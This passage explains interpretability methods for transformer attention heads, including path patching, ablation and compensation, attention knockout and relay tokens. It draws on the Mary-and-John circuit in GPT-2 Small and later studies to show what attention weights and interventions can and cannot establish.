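The best-known case in which large weights were a correct clue predates these tools. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. Their measure of this preference is the difference between the two names' scores before the final softmax, which averages 3.56.

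The study used path patching, which runs the model on the original sentence but replaces a head's output along one chosen route. The replacement comes from a run on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the route carried information the model needed to choose between the names.

Patching the direct route from each head to the output identified three heads that strongly supported the right name. Their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.59, which suggested that they attend to the right name and copy it.

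To test whether three attention heads copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name and applied each head's output-value circuit, as if the head had put all its weight on that name. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads also attend to the names but lower the score of the name they attend to, as in copy suppression. Attention weights alone don't distinguish these two heads from the three that copy.

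Wang and colleagues next investigated why the copying heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Four heads in earlier layers put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and change the copying heads' queries. When the researchers patched this route, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four earlier heads therefore help the model choose "Mary" by steering the copying heads away from "John". A heatmap of their attention would highlight "John", which a reader might take for a mistake because the model answers "Mary".

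The four heads mostly pass on information that works more like a pointer to a place in the sentence than a copy of the name. Wang and colleagues patched the heads that supply these four with information. Changing the signal about where "John" first occurred produced at least 88 per cent of the reduction in the preference for "Mary" that came from patching the four heads themselves. Using a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

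### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues then removed all three copying heads at once. The preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started to do the copying. Someone who ran only this experiment would probably conclude that the three heads hardly mattered.

The same problem affects the "Sally" experiment. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention weights of all the heads they were not changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

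Wang and colleagues thought that the cause might be dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Models trained with it could therefore benefit from having substitutes. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that a later attention layer can compensate for a missing one even in models trained without dropout.

Some apparent compensation may have a simpler explanation. In the earlier "love" and "war" example, removing the copying heads also deactivated the head that suppressed "love", so the score fell by less than the copying heads had contributed, even though no other head had replaced them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the intact model already contains this sort of opposition. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were counterweights of this kind. The paper also cites Rushing and Nanda, who trace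 part of the effect to layer normalisation, which rescales the model's vectors and can therefore enlarge the remaining contributions when one is removed.

In either case, the drop understates what the removed head contributed. Researchers can check for this by removing the head twice, once with the other heads' outputs frozen and once without. In the "love" and "war" example, the score of "love" falls by 4 with the suppressing head frozen and by 2.2 without freezing. If the two drops differ greatly, a small drop without freezing does not mean the head was irrelevant.

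Removing some heads can also lead researchers to overestimate what the remaining heads normally contribute. After Wang and colleagues removed the copying heads, eight other heads had a large direct effect on the answer. This shows what the eight can do without the copying heads, but not what they contributed in the intact model, where two of them attended equally to both names.

Compensation also makes it harder to compare a head's weights with its importance. In their survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) report that Michel and colleagues could remove some heads with large average weights with almost no loss in performance, while some less prominent heads were critical. This is good evidence that large weights don't make a head indispensable. But Kadem and Zheng also note that such tests assume each head's effect is independent of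 the others, so a head may seem unimportant only because another can replace it.

### Cutting a single link

Attention knockout is more precise than removing a head, which disables everything the head does. It blocks attention from one position to another by setting the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. The token stays in the text, and all other positions can still attend to it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) applied this method to factual statements in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject of the statement, across several middle and upper layers, lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 60 per cent.

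*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) shows how to add controls. A typical question is whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or a Caucasian American to speak about Feng Shui, or whether either would do. A matching version replaces the Chinese person with someone who has no connection to Feng Shui. The paper measures binding strength as the difference between the two versions in how strongly the model favours "either", in log odds.

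In each model, they looked for heads whose attention from the people to the cultural item distinguished the two versions, and found two or three. They then cut the links from one person to the item in those heads only:

| Model | Binding strength before | Change after cutting the related person's link | Change after cutting the unrelated person's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.45 | −23.5% | +5.8% |
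| Gemma-2-9B | 1.95 | −13.2% | +5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | −16.4% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.91 | −12.3% | +5.3% |

The last column rules out that cutting just any link in these heads would have weakened the binding. As a second control, Floro and Benedetto cut the related person's link in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times per model. The average change was at most 0.2 per cent, and none of the 400 trials matched the effect of the selected heads.

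They acknowledge some circularity, since they chose the heads because they distinguished the same two versions later used in the test. But they made that choice from attention weights alone, so the knockout could still have failed. Doubling the link's contribution raised the share of cultural questions that the models answered with the related person by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, while cutting the link lowered it by 2.2 to 4.5 points. An effect that reverses when the link is strengthened instead of cut is harder to dismiss as damage to the model.

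Even so, most of the binding survives when these links are cut. Floro and Benedetto regard their percentages as a lower bound, because later layers can compensate and their search misses heads that spread their attention widely. They also infer that the mechanism forms before models learn to follow instructions, because cutting the same links weakens binding by 9.0 to 17.4 per cent in versions without that training. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the binding strength in the earlier version of Mistral-7B is 0.044, so a 9 per cent reduction is about 0.004 in log odds.

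### When information takes another route

Information can also bypass a cut link by travelling through other tokens. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. It gives fewer correct answers when the question comes before the image than when it comes after. They cut the links from the answer position to the question, to the image, or to a random piece of text of the same size, in all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 yes-or-no examples, in percentage points:

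| Link cut from the answer to | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| The image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When the question came first, cutting the link to the question changed the net result by one example out of 250. The question could still have influenced the answer through the image patches, because other measurements by Abhinandan and colleagues show that an earlier question alters the patches' vectors, and the answer position still attends to those. When the question came last, cutting the link to the image changed nothing, presumably because the question tokens already contained information from the image.

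Abhinandan and colleagues call tokens that pass on information in this way relay tokens, and explain that their test measures only what the answer position collects directly. But in their main text they conclude that the position of the question changes "what the answer is computed from", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. When they also cut the relay tokens' links, the loss from blocking the image in the question-first prompt rose from 9.6 to 20.4 points, although they say this broader test behaves less cleanly.

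Accuracy before any cut was also low, at 57.6 and 58.8 per cent, while always answering "yes" would be right about half the time. The model therefore had little accuracy above that baseline to lose, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the zeros.

### Does a head keep its role in other texts?

Heads often do more than a single task suggests. Kamath and colleagues name heads for what they do in one prompt and do not expect them to play only that role elsewhere. Luger and colleagues examined heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of texts. Earlier research had identified one of them as a head that measures the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. They found that it also attends between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of a year such as 1776. It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones,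 a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its features on individual examples had suggested.

The head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions was activated most strongly by texts of other kinds. It seems to copy whatever content the model has already marked as relevant, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has this one general role, but they are not fully convinced. The description "attends to the correct answer" was accurate for the original prompt, but probably too narrow.

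Another head seems to connect places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the ordinary texts that strongly activate the head don't fit this description, and some aren't about places at all, so the description covers only part of what the head does.

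One ordinary text about a trip to Zambia shows why such heads are hard to interpret from their weights. When processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The expanded score showed that an Ivory Coast feature matched a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had written there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. These results fit the idea that the head responds to a country that doesn't belong, but they don't explain why Ivory Coast had so much more effect than most of the others.

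### What each kind of evidence supports

The Mary and John study includes a weight, interventions and a traced mechanism, so it allows a direct comparison:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" | These heads matched the current position with "Mary" | Why they did so, and whether they raised or lowered the score of "Mary" |
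| Patching the route from four earlier heads lowers the preference for "Mary" | The preference depends on what this route carries | What the information is, and how the model uses it |
| Heads detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the other name | How the model reaches the answer in sentences of this type | Other routes in the same model, and other types of text |

These correspond to the match, dependence and process claims from the first section. A weight can still help someone investigate a process claim, because it suggests where to intervene. An ablation with a clear effect and good controls is enough to support a dependence claim, even if nobody knows the mechanism. But an ablation without an effect supports very little until researchers have checked for compensation and relay tokens.

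A traced mechanism also has to be tested. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit retained 87 per cent of the preference for "Mary". A smaller set without the backup heads did about as well, so this result can't show that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were selected at random, but a deliberate search found selections for which the preferences differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original preference of 3.56. The full model therefore evidently contains mechanisms that the circuit omits.

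The causal account predicted a failure. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. But a reader who saw only the large attention weight on "Mary" would be unlikely to think of the test, because they would probably expect another mention of Mary to help.
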